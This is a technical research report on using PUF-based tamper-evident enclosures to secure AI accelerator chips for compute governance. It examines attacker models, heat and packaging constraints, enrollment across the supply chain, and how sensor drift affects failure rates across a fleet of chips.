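Most research on chip security aims to protect the user's secrets from other people. O'Gara and colleagues note that in governing AI chips, the user may be the attacker. They add that much of the existing work concerns smartcards and other low-power chips, while an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts and combines several dies in one package.

The number of people who might take part in an attack also changes. Petrie and Aarne distinguish these situations:

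| Situation | Likely attacker | People involved | Must the attack stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | AI company | A small number of trusted employees | Yes |
| Checking compliance with a treaty | State | Perhaps hundreds of specialists | Yes |
| Enforcing a treaty after a state breaks it | State | Perhaps thousands of experts | No |
| Protecting a model from theft | Outsider or rogue employee | No estimate | Not necessarily |

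The need for secrecy limits what an attacker can do. A company has to worry about whistleblowers, although Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in cheating on emissions tests. A state that has openly left a treaty doesn't need secrecy, so it can set up a production line for opening chips.

The number of chips an attacker needs matters as much as the number of people. Suppose an attack ruins nine chips out of ten. A thief who wants a model's weights, which are the same on every chip that runs the model, needs ten chips on average. An owner who wants 10,000 unrestricted chips has to start with about 100,000. An enclosure too weak to protect a model could therefore still make it very expensive to escape a limit on computing. This advantage shrinks as the attacker practices. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures,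 but they find it hard to estimate the cost of opening each additional device.

The prototype tests do not provide that number. Tests of the capacitive cover included only two repaired holes and excluded drilling very narrow holes and removing a whole cover. An owner could spend months trying both of these excluded methods and ruin many packages before tampering with one that mattered.

A state may also help to design the enclosure it later attacks, because several governments would need to trust an international system. Petrie and Aarne warn that a government could use this role to introduce a subtle weakness, such as vulnerability to a particular laser attack. It would then not have to discover the flaw.

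O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs, so that a successful method of tampering works on only a fraction of the chips. They also point out that companies replace accelerators after about two or three years, and each new generation can fix known weaknesses. But a state that found a way into an older generation could keep using those chips.

### Projects and standards in 2025 and 2026

No published prototype, funded project or standard from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply an enclosure PUF to AI hardware. Unpublished work may exist, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumors of advanced hardware-security projects in the US government.

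The closest match is *AI Chip Enclosures*, an unsigned and undated plan for a startup. It proposes wrapping AI chips in a layer with a PUF that nobody could penetrate, remove or reproduce undetected. The document includes a request for advisers, money and team members but shows no prototype.

Other projects share the aim, but their descriptions do not mention PUFs. The startup TamperSec describes its product as a secure enclosure wrapped around AI chips. In a job advertisement for the company, jonathan h lists designing sensor layers and conductive traces among the tasks. A team listed by PL Network is designing tamper-proof AI hardware that would check rules locally. The team says it has demonstrated prototypes and raised philanthropic seed funding.

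IFP, a US think tank, has called for funding of about $30 million for a three-year program to develop hardware that can verify how people use AI. The program does not yet exist. IFP's plan includes an anti-tamper enclosure and a "physically unclonable private key", but IFP does not say that the key should come from the enclosure.

Research on PUFs for tamper detection continues outside AI. The Fraunhofer demonstrator in *PUF-Based Tamper Protection for Global Satellite Navigation* (2025) combines a more flexible wrapped foil with a smaller measuring circuit. A 2026 program from the German research initiative SPP Nano Security lists a project by the Technical University of Munich and Fraunhofer AISEC on a tamper sensor that responds to mechanical strain, for use with PUFs. Recent work that connects PUFs with AI concerns other types of PUF. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication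 and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes PUFs made from a chip's own circuits, and *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) covers software PUFs.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) state in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips, which makes it hard for governments to require such protection. They also expect early versions of their system to need occasional physical inspections. Petrie and Aarne's development plan starts with seals, locks and cameras, and they advise against relying on unproven technology. They estimate that adapting these methods to data centers would take two to ten person-years.

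## Could a fingerprinted layer cover a palm-sized accelerator package?

The coating PUF was designed for small chips such as those in smartcards, and the capacitive foil for a circuit board with modest power needs. An accelerator package is about as wide as a palm and gives off more than a kilowatt of heat. Petrie and Aarne suggest an enclosure could sit at chip level, leaving less surface to attack, although a larger one might still be needed to keep tools away from the chip. They also want the enclosure to work with air and liquid cooling without adding much thermal resistance. None of the prototypes had to do this at such high power.

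### The package, face by face

AMD's MI300X, an accelerator introduced in 2023, is a realistic example of a palm-sized package. It measures 76.8 by 72.0 mm and is 4.9 mm thick, according to TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*. The top and underside each have an area of about 55 square centimeters, and the four sides together have about 15.

*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives 1,000 to 1,400 watts for Nvidia's Blackwell packages and up to 2,300 watts for their successor, Rubin. Users can set a lower limit for Rubin in software, and Nvidia offers 1,800 watts as the more efficient setting. Both generations have two large processor dies and eight stacks of memory. Each die is close to the largest size that a chipmaking machine can expose at once, a "reticle" of 26 by 33 mm, so the two cover about 16 square centimeters. *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip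 for the first time* (Tom's Hardware) notes that Rubin's heat spreader is about as large as Blackwell's, but the exact size of the package is harder to establish. The calculations below therefore combine the MI300X's dimensions with Nvidia's power figures.

An attacker finds something different on each face:

- **Top.** A metal lid usually covers the dies, and a cold plate presses on the lid. Nearly all the heat leaves this way. Behind the lid is the bare silicon through which a laser can probe the transistors.
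- **Sides.** These are less than 5 mm high and expose the edge of the substrate and, depending on the lid, the gap beneath it. An attacker coming from here could aim for the wiring between the processor and its memory, which carries model weights.
- **Underside.** Contacts for power and data cover it. At about 1 volt, 1,200 watts means a current of about 1,200 amperes, which takes a great many contacts.

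### The wiring faces down

The Philips coating PUF has its sensors in the chip's top layer of wiring, directly beneath the coating, but in an accelerator package this layer faces down.

*Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026) models a package based on the MI300X. Four input-output dies sit on a silicon interposer, and each carries two compute dies. Hybrid bonding joins the compute dies to the input-output dies by pressing their copper pads together without solder. The input-output dies have vertical wires through their silicon, so they can make contact on both faces. The compute dies have no such wires in the basic design, so they can make contact only on the face that carries their wiring, and that face must point down.

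A sprayed coating full of particles could not go on the die's bonded face, because hybrid bonding needs two extremely flat surfaces in direct contact and the coating would keep them apart. It would also protect the wrong side. Sensors on the bonded face could not detect damage to the back of the die, because a comb sensor's electric field reaches about as far as the spacing between its teeth, a few micrometers (µm), while the silicon behind the transistors is usually tens or hundreds of micrometers thick.

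### What sensing from the back would need

A coating on the back of a die needs its own electrodes there, and wires connecting them to a measuring circuit. Watson and colleagues describe blank pieces of silicon on top of the MI300X's compute dies, which stiffen the package and help carry heat away. A manufacturer might be able to replace each blank with a sensor die that holds the electrodes and wires on its upper side, and spray the coating onto that.

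The sensor die should also contain the measuring circuit, because the Philips sensors had a capacitance of only about 0.18 picofarads, and a long wire to a circuit elsewhere could add more than that. With the circuit on the sensor die, only power and digital data would need to pass through the compute die below. The vertical wires for these would still take up area on the compute die. Watson and colleagues note the same drawback in a taller design that stacks one compute die on another.

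Their yield model, which gives an idea of the manufacturing cost, assumes that each added die has a 99 percent chance of attaching correctly. A stack of one input-output die and two compute dies would therefore be assembled correctly 97.0 percent of the time, and adding a sensor die would lower this to 96.1 percent. The manufacturer could test each stack before final assembly, and would then lose only the failed stack rather than the whole package.

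The lid creates another problem because metal close to a capacitive sensor affects its reading. In the Rubin package, the layer between the lid and the cold plate is liquid metal, and Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia plates the lid with gold to keep this liquid from corroding it. A fixed, grounded metal film over the coating would screen the sensors from anything above, much as the foil's copper shield does, and would add almost no thermal resistance.

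Even before any measurement, a back-side coating would block laser probing until the attacker removed some of it. The titanium nitride in the Philips coating absorbs the infrared light that attackers use to see through silicon.

The size of the dies makes it harder to protect a key. Covering 16 square centimeters would take about 111,000 Philips sensors, each 120 µm wide. They would give a very long fingerprint, but the protection depends on how much of it an attacker's hole destroys. If a small hole disturbed one sensor and its eight neighbors, at three bits each, the attacker would be missing at most 27 bits. To destroy 128 bits, a hole would have to disturb at least 43 sensors, a patch about 0.8 mm across, and an ion beam can make a much smaller hole.

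Long electrodes that cross the whole die, like those in the foil, would work better than separate combs, because cutting one electrode would disturb many readings. A chip manufacturer could make these electrodes much finer than a circuit-board manufacturer can, but no published prototype combines them with a random coating on the back of a die.

### The temperature cost of each layer

Heat flowing through a layer creates a temperature difference between its two faces:

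Δ*T* = *q* · *t* / *k*,

where *q* is the heat flux (watts per square meter), *t* the thickness and *k* the thermal conductivity. At 1,200 watts over 16 square centimeters, *q* is 750,000 watts per square meter.

The foil is 243 µm thick. Its polymer layers account for 129 µm of this and its copper layers for the other 114. Plastics of this kind conduct about 0.2 watts per meter and degree, so the polymer alone would cost

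750,000 × 0.000129 / 0.2 ≈ 480 °C.

The table applies the same formula to other positions and materials. The conductivities are typical textbook values, and the value for the ceramic is an assumption because the published test results for the Philips coating don't include its thermal conductivity.

| Layer and position | Thickness | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Area | Cost at 1,200 W | Cost at 2,300 W |
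|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil's polymer, on the dies | 129 µm | 0.2 | 16 cm² | 480 °C | 930 °C |
| Foil's polymer, on the lid | 129 µm | 0.2 | 55 cm² | 140 °C | 270 °C |
| Foil's copper, on the dies | 114 µm | 400 | 16 cm² | 0.2 °C | 0.4 °C |
| Ceramic coating, on the dies | 6 µm | 1 | 16 cm² | 4.5 °C | 8.6 °C |

The figures for the lid are optimistic because they are based on heat spreading evenly across it. Those for the dies don't account for the share of the heat that comes from the memory stacks, but they also don't account for hot spots, where the flux is well above average. Correcting these simplifications would not make the foil workable, because a chip would shut down long before it reached such temperatures.

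The cooling system leaves little room for the temperature drop that a coating would add. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack uses liquid at 45 °C, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If the silicon has to stay below about 100 °C, the total drop across all the layers between the transistors and the liquid can't exceed about 55 °C. The ceramic coating would take up 8 percent of that allowance at 1,200 watts and 16 percent at 2,300 watts. An operator could compensate with cooler liquid or a lower power limit, but both cost money.

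Future packages may leave even less room for a security layer. In *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026) simulated memory mounted on top of a processor and found that the height of the stack was the main limit on what the design could withstand. Any security layer on top would use up some of the few degrees of temperature margin that the memory also needs.

Thinning the foil would not solve the problem, because the polymer would have to be about 1.3 µm thick in total, a hundredth of its present thickness, to add no more than 5 °C at 1,200 watts. Replacing the polymer would work better. Alumina, a common electronic ceramic, conducts at least 20 watts per meter per degree Celsius, so 129 µm of it would add about 5 °C. A rigid ceramic sheet would also need a soft, heat-conducting layer on each side to fill the gaps, and those layers would raise the temperature further.

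### Fitting enough nodes on the package

Even if the foil doesn't have to carry the heat, it needs enough area for its nodes. Maringer and Hiller put the minimum for a 128-bit key at 459 differential nodes, or 918 capacitances, at three bits per node. The 2019 cover has only 256 capacitances on a sheet 140 mm square.

Fitting more capacitances on a smaller sheet leaves fewer crossings for each one. The original cover has about 1,800 crossings in each 77-square-millimeter patch, or 23.5 per square millimeter. Immler and colleagues treat the crossings as independent, so their random variations partly cancel and the spread of each capacitance grows only with the square root of its number of crossings. A capacitance with a quarter as many crossings therefore has half the spread and holds one bit less.

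On a face 80 mm square, each of the 918 capacitances gets 7.0 square millimeters and 164 crossings. The spread falls from 29.6 to

29.6 × √(164 / 1,800) ≈ 8.9 femtofarads (fF).

With intervals of 3.4 fF, the entropy is log₂(4.13 × 8.9 / 3.4), or about 3.4 bits per node. With the wider intervals that allow for temperature, it is about 2.5 bits. The next table gives the same calculation for the MI300X and for two larger areas, all with the original track width.

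| Area covered | Capacitances | Area of each | Spread of a node | Bits per node | With allowance for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 cover, 140 × 140 mm | 256 | 77 mm² | 29.6 fF | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Square face, 80 × 80 mm | 918 | 7.0 mm² | 8.9 fF | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| MI300X, 76.8 × 72.0 mm | 918 | 6.0 mm² | 8.3 fF | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Accelerator module, 102 × 165 mm | 918 | 18 mm² | 14.5 fF | 4.1 | 3.2 |
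| Substrate planned for 2027, 120 × 150 mm | 918 | 20 mm² | 15.0 fF | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The values for temperature may be too pessimistic. Immler and colleagues found that nodes with larger differences between their two capacitances tended to drift more. If drift shrinks in proportion to the spread, the MI300X-sized foil could use intervals of about 4.3 fF and hold about 3.0 bits per node. But they measured this drift only between −20 and +60 °C, and a foil next to a working accelerator could get hotter.

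Even with enough bits per node, 459 nodes might be too few, because the bound assumes that a hole destroys 18 percent of them. In a grid of 17 driven pairs and 27 receiving electrodes, a hole that cut one electrode in each layer would damage only 43 nodes, or 9 percent.

Finer tracks would fix this. With tracks and gaps of 50 µm, a 0.3-millimeter hole would cut at least two electrodes in each layer. It would damage 59 nodes (13 percent) if the two driven electrodes belonged to the same pair and 84 (18 percent) if they did not. The total variation would stay the same if the edges of the copper were as rough as before, because each crossing would vary about half as much but there would be four times as many crossings.

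The bound is also only a minimum. About 1,400 nodes would certainly be enough if each held two bits. With that many nodes on the MI300X's top face, each would hold about 2.5 bits at a steady temperature, but only 1.6 with the original allowance for temperature. The foil would therefore need better temperature compensation, a larger area or a process with more random variation.

### Less distance to drill

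The empty space under the 2019 cover helps protect the circuit board from drilling. The cover's surface is 7.4 mm above the board, and Immler and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a very thin drill can reach about 15 times its own diameter. A 0.3 mm drill would therefore stop after 4.5 mm, well short of the board. The entire MI300X is only 4.9 mm thick, so a foil wrapped tightly around it would be a few millimeters from the dies at most, within reach of that drill. A 0.1 mm drill could reach 1.5 mm deep and may pass between the tracks of the original mesh without cutting any.

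Lasers would also become more useful to attackers. They tend to make cone-shaped holes that are wider at the top, which is a disadvantage in a deep enclosure but matters less in a shallow one. A package-sized foil would need finer tracks for this reason too, even if its fingerprint already had enough entropy.

Wrapping the sides is also difficult. When Immler and colleagues bent the flaps of their covers, the tight bends seem to have caused tiny cracks in the copper, which produced outlying readings. A foil around a package less than 5 mm high would need two right-angle bends within that height. The package also warps slightly as it heats and cools. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia added a stiffening frame to Rubin to reduce this warping. A foil glued to the package would stretch with any remaining movement.

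### Radio waves under the lid

Radio sensing would need no layer in the path of the heat. The metal lid could serve as the wall of a small cavity, with an antenna inside. Echoes in a closed metal cavity build up at certain frequencies, its resonances. For a flat, empty cavity with sides *a* and *b*, the lower resonances are at

*f* = (*c* / 2) · √((*m* / *a*)² + (*n* / *b*)²),

where *c* is the speed of light and *m* and *n* are whole numbers from 1 upward. With the outline of the MI300X, the lowest is at about 2.9 gigahertz (GHz). Counting the combinations of *m* and *n* gives only 12 resonances below 9 GHz, the top of the band that Staat and colleagues used. By the standard approximation for a large cavity, an empty metal box the size of their Dell server has about 7,000 resonances between 2 and 9 GHz. With only 12, the response is a simple curve that depends mostly on the shape of the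 lid, which is the same in every package of that model.

The real space would be worse than an empty cavity because the dies fill most of it and touch the lid through a heat-conducting layer, leaving only a narrow ring around the edge. Silicon and the substrate would also absorb part of the signal. In the server tests, the first centimeter of a needle had little effect, and this cavity is much shallower than a centimeter. The same limit may not apply here, since the field has a different shape in such a flat space, but nobody appears to have measured it.

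Higher frequencies would help because the empty cavity would have roughly 2,000 or more resonances at 100 GHz. The measuring circuit would then need millimeter-wave antennas and electronics inside the package, and a way to tell an intrusion from the effects of heat.

The tray that holds the accelerators looks like a better place for radio sensing. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin compute tray has no fans or cables. Fans caused some of the largest disturbances in the Dell server, and loose cables can move. Coolant flow, heat and technicians exchanging trays would still affect the response. A tray-sized system would also have the same trouble detecting needles close to a metal wall.

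### Three places for the layer

The options differ mainly in whether the heat has to pass through the layer and how many holes it needs.

| | On the dies | Around the edge and underside | Outside the cold plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable layer | Thin ceramic coating | Foil or a mesh inside the circuit board | Foil |
| Heat passing through it | Almost all | Little | Little, if liquid carries the heat out |
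| Measuring circuit | In a sensor die under the coating | In the package or on the board beneath it | On the enclosed board |
| Openings | Vertical wires to the sensor die | Thousands of contacts, or gaps for the board's wiring | Coolant pipes, power and data connections |
| What it leaves exposed | Memory wiring, sides and underside | The top of the package | Nothing by design, except at the openings and seams |

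The underside is the hardest face to cover directly. If the contacts are 1 mm apart, there are about 5,500 of them on an area the size of the MI300X. With contacts 0.5 mm wide, only two tracks of the original width would fit between neighboring contacts. Each contact would also leave an opening in the layer wider than a 0.3 mm hole. An attacker could drill through a power contact and probably lose nothing important, since hundreds of others carry the same supply.

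It would be easier to leave the underside alone and protect the circuit board below it with a second cover and a vertical barrier, as in the full 2019 design. A foil around the sides could join that barrier. The top would still need its own protection, such as a ceramic coating, because an attacker could unscrew the cold plate.

An enclosure around the package, the board and the cold plate avoids the worst conflicts, but it depends on liquid cooling. Liquid enters through one pipe, picks up the heat and leaves through another, so the foil only has to withstand the temperature inside. If all 1,200 watts had to pass through a foil the size of an accelerator module, there would still be a temperature difference of about 46 °C across the polymer, even with the heat spread perfectly evenly, and the outside air would then have to carry the heat away.

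The larger enclosure also simplifies the power supply. If it contains the voltage regulators and receives about 50 volts, supplying 1,200 watts requires only 24 amperes, which a few thick conductors can carry. An attacker would have to get inside the enclosure before tampering with the regulated voltage at the chip.

Data connections are less convenient. Each Rubin package has 36 fast links to the rack's switches, according to Chu and colleagues, and a connection to the main processor. These signals can leave through inner layers of the circuit board, but the vertical barrier needs gaps to let them pass. A coolant pipe needs a much wider opening. The pipe would have to be metal, with a bend or a mesh collar where it enters, and the cold plate would need a base thick enough to delay an attacker cutting through from the coolant side.

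The measuring circuit would sit on the enclosed board. A grid of 17 driven pairs and 27 receiving electrodes has 61 electrodes, so connecting both ends of each, as the existing cover does, takes 122 wires. At the speed of the 2019 circuit, reading every node ten times would take about 1.4 seconds. Immler and colleagues estimate that reading all the receiving electrodes at once would bring a single scan of their smaller mesh below 5 milliseconds. Scaling that estimate to the larger mesh gives about 10 milliseconds per scan, or a tenth of a second for ten scans.

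Interference could be a larger problem than speed. The circuit measures currents of a few nanoamperes while more than a thousand amperes flow nearby. At its measuring frequency of 33.3 kilohertz, a magnetic field penetrates about 0.36 mm into copper. The foil's inner shield is only 0.012 mm thick, so although it blocks electric fields, it would hardly weaken the magnetic fields from the power supply. The device could derive its key before the accelerator starts to compute, when currents are low, but live sensing would have to work under full load, which no published test has covered.

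Size is less of an obstacle here than on the package. OAM 2.0, a common standard for accelerator modules, allows boards of 102 by 165 mm (3D InCites, 2024). That is 86 percent of the area of the 2019 cover, enough for 459 nodes of three bits each, even with the allowance for temperature. Nvidia's Rubin boards are less suitable. Each holds two accelerators, a main processor and eight sockets for replaceable memory, so a technician could not change a memory module without breaking the enclosure.

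Packages are also becoming larger than a palm. TrendForce (2026) reports that the chip manufacturer TSMC now mass-produces packages with room for 5.5 reticles of silicon. 3D InCites puts the substrate for that size at more than 100 by 100 mm, which leaves at most a millimeter on either side of an OAM board for a wall and its seam. The next size, planned for 2027, needs a substrate of 120 by 150 mm, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next gen CoWoS roadmap*. That substrate is wider than the OAM board, so the package's makers will need a larger board format, and they could reserve space for an enclosure when they design it.

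## Recording and re-checking the fingerprint over a chip's service life

The first fingerprint of an accelerator module's enclosure can be recorded only after the module is complete and closed. By then the chip inside has passed through a foundry, a packaging company, a test house and a board assembler. The module then travels by truck to a data center and perhaps later to a repair shop. Every later check compares the enclosure with that first record, so a mistake or fraud in the record stays hidden for the life of the chip.

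No published design appears to cover the whole sequence for an AI chip. The table combines steps from papers on existing enclosures with the requirements for a foil that encloses the package, its board and its cold plate.

| Stage | Who measures | What they store | Who signs | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Packaging company | The chip's identity key and a parts list | Chip designer | Foundry and packaging company |
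| Burn-in | Test house | Test results | Test house | Test house |
| Board assembly and sealing | The module itself, watched by an enroller | Helper data inside, public key and reference outside | Enroller | Board assembler, enroller and maker of the measuring chip |
| Shipping | The module, on arrival | Result of the first start | The module | Whoever runs the arrival check |
| Operation | The module, at every start and while running | Failed starts and drift | The module | Maker of the measuring chip |
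| Repair | Repair center | New helper data, key and reference | Enroller | Repair center and enroller |
| Retirement | Inspector | Entry on a list of withdrawn keys | Verifier | Witnesses to the chip's destruction |

### Before the enclosure exists

At packaging, a chip needs an identifier that will stay with it through the later stages. A printed serial number is too easy to copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a unique identifier protected by a private key or a PUF, and estimates that it would take one to three years to develop. This identifier would show which chip is responding, but not whether anyone has opened it.

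The factory that makes the chip may be dishonest. A designer could include two sets of fuses, one that lets the enroller read out the PUF when burned and another that blocks further reading. *COMA* (2019), a design for chips from untrusted foundries, warns that a foundry could burn the first set, read the key and repair the fuses before delivery. Its chip therefore encrypts each response with the enrollment authority's public key, so only the authority can read it.

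COMA also describes a "pseudo-PUF", for example a small cipher whose key the foundry knows. Its outputs look random, but the foundry can calculate all of them. Similarly, a measuring chip in an enclosure could output invented capacitances instead of measuring the foil. Enrollment and every later check would then succeed, even if someone had cut the foil to pieces. To check for this, enrollers could drill into a random sample of finished modules and confirm that they lose their keys.

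Burn-in means running new chips hot, often at a raised voltage, so that weak ones fail before delivery. A fingerprint enrolled before burn-in would come from materials that are still settling. The designers of the glitter-filled prototype recommended temperature cycles before enrollment for the same reason.

### Soldering, clamping and the gap they leave

The fingerprint of a coating or foil on the package itself could be recorded before the package goes onto a board, but it might no longer match the record after assembly. Lead-free solder melts at around 220 °C, and assembly ovens usually go somewhat higher. The foil's published aging tests went no higher than 110 °C. A flexible circuit board can survive soldering, but the fingerprint might still change, because it consists of differences of typically about 30 femtofarads (fF) between capacitances of about 50,000 fF. None of the published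 foil tests compares these differences before and after soldering.

Mounting a cold plate adds pressure, and the plate's metal can change the electric field around a nearby sensor. Mechanical stress caused problems even under the gentler conditions of Immler and colleagues' tests, which required mounting and removing the covers repeatedly. After the aging test, the only nodes that behaved critically were in the bent flaps, which no resin or coating held in place.

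Enrolling after soldering and clamping avoids these problems but leaves the earlier stages unprotected. If a board assembler adds a wiretap to the memory lines, the enroller seals it in and the enclosure protects it. Petrie and Aarne describe another risk of adding hardware after manufacture: someone could divert some of the chips before they receive it. Those chips would never enter the system.

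O'Gara and colleagues suggest component pairing, in which the parts of an accelerator compare identifiers and work only in their original combination. If the packaging company records which parts belong together, the enroller can check the parts against that record just before sealing the enclosure. This would reveal a swapped part that has an identifier, but not an extra wire. To find one, the enroller would have to inspect boards by eye or X-ray and take some of them apart.

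### Who signs the first record

In the Philips scheme, one trusted enroller signs each chip's first record. Tuyls and colleagues hard-wire the enroller's public key into every chip, so a thief who stole the matching private key could sign false records for all of them. They also require a fixed temperature during enrollment.

For AI chips, the enroller, the verifier and the owner may be rivals. *Theoretical framework for physical unclonable functions, including quantum readout* (2019) assigns these roles to different people. A certifier measures the PUF, then gives the list of expected responses to one person and the object to another. If a chip manufacturer acts as certifier for a foreign government, the government has to trust the manufacturer not to keep a copy of the list or enroll a fake.

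Petrie and colleagues conclude that the supply chain for enclosures must be secured and monitored to the satisfaction of all parties. One way to do this would be to require every party to sign each enrollment record. A dishonest party could then block an enrollment but not approve one alone. Joint signatures would not help if all the parties relied on the same rigged measuring chip.

Each party could instead measure the bare foil with its own circuit, since different circuits give nearly the same readings. But anyone who measures a foil this precisely also learns the fingerprint used to derive its key.

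The parties could avoid this conflict by recording the foil's absolute capacitances, rounded to the nearest 1,000 fF. The device already rejects any that differ from their average by more than 15 percent, or about 7,500 fF. The rounded values would show changes of that size, which even the repaired holes caused. They would reveal almost nothing about the key, because the differences that supply it are far smaller.

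### Shipping

A module with an enclosure PUF can be shipped without power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips with battery-backed sensors could be powered continuously during shipment, much as some goods are kept refrigerated.

On arrival, the module should first try to rebuild its key using the helper data from the factory. If it succeeds, the foil is still close to its enrolled state, and the owner can connect the coolant and start using the module. If transport or installation has shifted the readings, the module can then enroll again, but it must rebuild the old key before it creates a new one. Otherwise, the new enrollment would accept any change to the foil in transit, including tampering. Garb and colleagues included shipment and re-enrollment in the life cycle of their FORTRESS module.

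### How far heat moves the readings

Immler and colleagues tested three covers without resin in a climate chamber between −20 and +60 °C. They used the same measuring circuit for all three and exposed it to the same temperatures. The circuit measures capacitance differences in points, with 500 points equal to about 6.6 fF.

After compensation, no node in the published group drifted by as much as 130 points. The team used this figure to set the width of the quantization intervals:

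width = 2 × 3.29 × noise + 2 × drift = 2 × 3.29 × 39 + 2 × 130 ≈ 517 points,

which they round to 500. With the stored offsets, each reading starts in the middle of its interval and can move about 250 points in either direction before its symbol changes.

In 2022, Garb and colleagues analyzed temperature data from the same project and found much larger changes. The largest change from a reference at 20 °C was 1,500 points, at 60 °C, and most changes were within 700 points. A change of 700 points puts a reading in the neighboring interval, and one of 1,500 puts it three intervals away.

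The difference probably comes from the choice of nodes. The compensation does not explain it, because both papers subtract the average of each group of 16 nodes. But the 2019 figure describes only one of the cover's eight groups, which Immler and colleagues considered representative, while the 2022 analysis covers the whole foil, so a designer should plan for the larger figure. However, the 2019 paper also states that temperature typically caused errors in fewer than three to five nodes, which would be surprising if many nodes had moved by several hundred points.

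Wider intervals would tolerate more drift, but each node would then contribute less to the key. The table shows the interval width and entropy given by the 2019 formulas for four amounts of drift.

| Drift allowed | Interval width | Entropy per node | Entropy of the 23 nodes damaged by a 0.3 mm hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 points | 517 points | 4.2 bits | 96 bits |
| 400 points | 1,057 points | 3.1 bits | 72 bits |
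| 700 points | 1,657 points | 2.5 bits | 57 bits |
| 1,500 points | 3,257 points | 1.5 bits | 35 bits |

The last column makes wide intervals look better than they are. A hole reliably shifts those 23 nodes by at least 500 points, but a shift of 1,600 would go unnoticed in an interval 3,257 points wide. Intervals wide enough to tolerate all the heat drift would also hide much of the damage.

Better compensation looks more promising. Between 0 and 60 °C, the spread of the values grew by 207 points, or about 9 percent, which fits with nodes with larger values tending to drift more. If heat scaled up every value by 9 percent, a node at 2,241 points would move by about 200 and a node at 7,000 by about 650, which would fit the range that Garb and colleagues give for most nodes. The device could then remove much of the drift by dividing all the readings by one factor. It could estimate the temperature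 from the absolute capacitances, which closely follow temperature. Maringer and Hiller also expect linear or more complex fits to remove a broad range of predictable effects.

### Humidity and age

For the aging test, Immler and colleagues dried covers at up to 110 °C, exposed them to 90 °C at 85 percent relative humidity, and dried them again, repeating the cycle several times. Afterwards, most values were back within 30 points of enrollment, a very small difference compared with the intervals.

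The result is encouraging for the copper and plastic, but it is weaker evidence about a foil in use, because the comparison with enrollment followed a drying step and a working device may have to rebuild its key while the foil is still damp. The paper does not give the length of each step, so readers cannot convert the test into years of service.

The team also left the measuring circuit out of the test because it planned to replace that circuit with a dedicated chip. Transistors change with use, and *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) reviews several aging processes that make silicon PUFs less reliable. The foil's randomness does not come from transistors, but its readings pass through an amplifier made of them. The device would register a slow change in the amplifier as a change in the foil.

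### Conditions around an accelerator

Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack uses 45 °C coolant, so a foil around a module in it would probably settle at 45 °C or somewhat above, near the upper end of the tested range. A foil around the package itself could get much closer to the temperature of the silicon, which may approach 100 °C. The wiretap code designed for the foil covers only +5 to +35 °C, so it would suit neither position.

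Liquid cooling could also make the starting temperature more predictable. If the operator always runs the coolant for a few minutes before switching on the module, the foil will be at about 45 °C each time the module derives the key. The enroller could then enroll the foil at that temperature and use narrower intervals. However, the error-correcting code would have little drift to correct, which could help an attacker. Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to work at the enrollment temperature so that the code can use its whole capacity to repair the damage.

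Accelerators often run near full power for weeks, with interruptions. Meta's training run for Llama 3 stopped about once every three hours. If the hardware cooled down at each stop, it would go through nearly 16,000 temperature cycles in five years at that rate. The real number is probably lower, since software can often restart a job without switching off the chips. Even a tenth of 16,000 would be far more than the several cycles in the foil's aging test.

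### How often a fleet would fail

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and restarts each one daily for five years. They rebuild their keys

100,000 × 365 × 5 = 182.5 million times.

Maringer and Hiller's target error rate of one in a million gives about 180 failures, and their target of one in a billion gives about 0.2. The number of failures depends on how many times the chips start, not on how long they run.

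| Starts per chip | Key reconstructions in five years | Failures at one in a million | Failures at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 6 million | 6 | 0.006 |
| Daily | 182.5 million | About 180 | 0.2 |
| At every stop, as often as in Meta's run | 1.6 billion | About 1,600 | 1.6 |

In the Philips scheme, a chip that computes a wrong key shuts down permanently, so the operator with daily restarts would lose 180 chips. Letting the chip measure again would prevent almost all these shutdowns. If the noise is independent between measurements, the chance of two failures in a row is one in a trillion. A second attempt barely helps an intruder, because drilled nodes will still give wrong readings.

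Repeating the measurement does not help against drift, because the drift is still there a second later. If the readings of 1 percent of the chips drifted too far within five years, the operator would lose 1,000 chips, more than five times as many as from noise at the weaker target. Many chips could also fail at once. For example, a coolant fault might warm a whole hall beyond the temperature range of its foils, and none of the chips could restart until the hall cooled down.

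Live sensing has to meet a stricter standard because it makes far more comparisons. The 2019 circuit, averaging ten readings, can complete a scan every 384 milliseconds, or about 410 million scans per chip in five years. For 128 nodes on each of 100,000 chips, that is about 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. To keep the expected number of false alarms below one, the alarm threshold for a single node must be about eight times the noise, or 6 fF. A 0.3 mm hole shifts the nodes it damages by at least 6.6 fF, which leaves almost no margin for drift. It would be better to raise the alarm only when several nodes shift together, since an unrepaired hole damages at least 23.

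### What an inspector can check

Rebuilding a key at every startup tests every chip without an inspector's visit, but the result comes from the device that may have been tampered with. An inspector who compares the readings with a reference has to establish that they were newly taken and come from the real foil.

*Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability by Understanding and Exploiting DRAM Timing* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to send a challenge from a list recorded at enrollment. The foil has only one response, so an owner could record it and replay it at later checks. The inspector could instead send a random number and have the measuring chip sign it along with fresh readings. The random number ensures that the signature is new, but a rigged measuring chip could still sign old readings.

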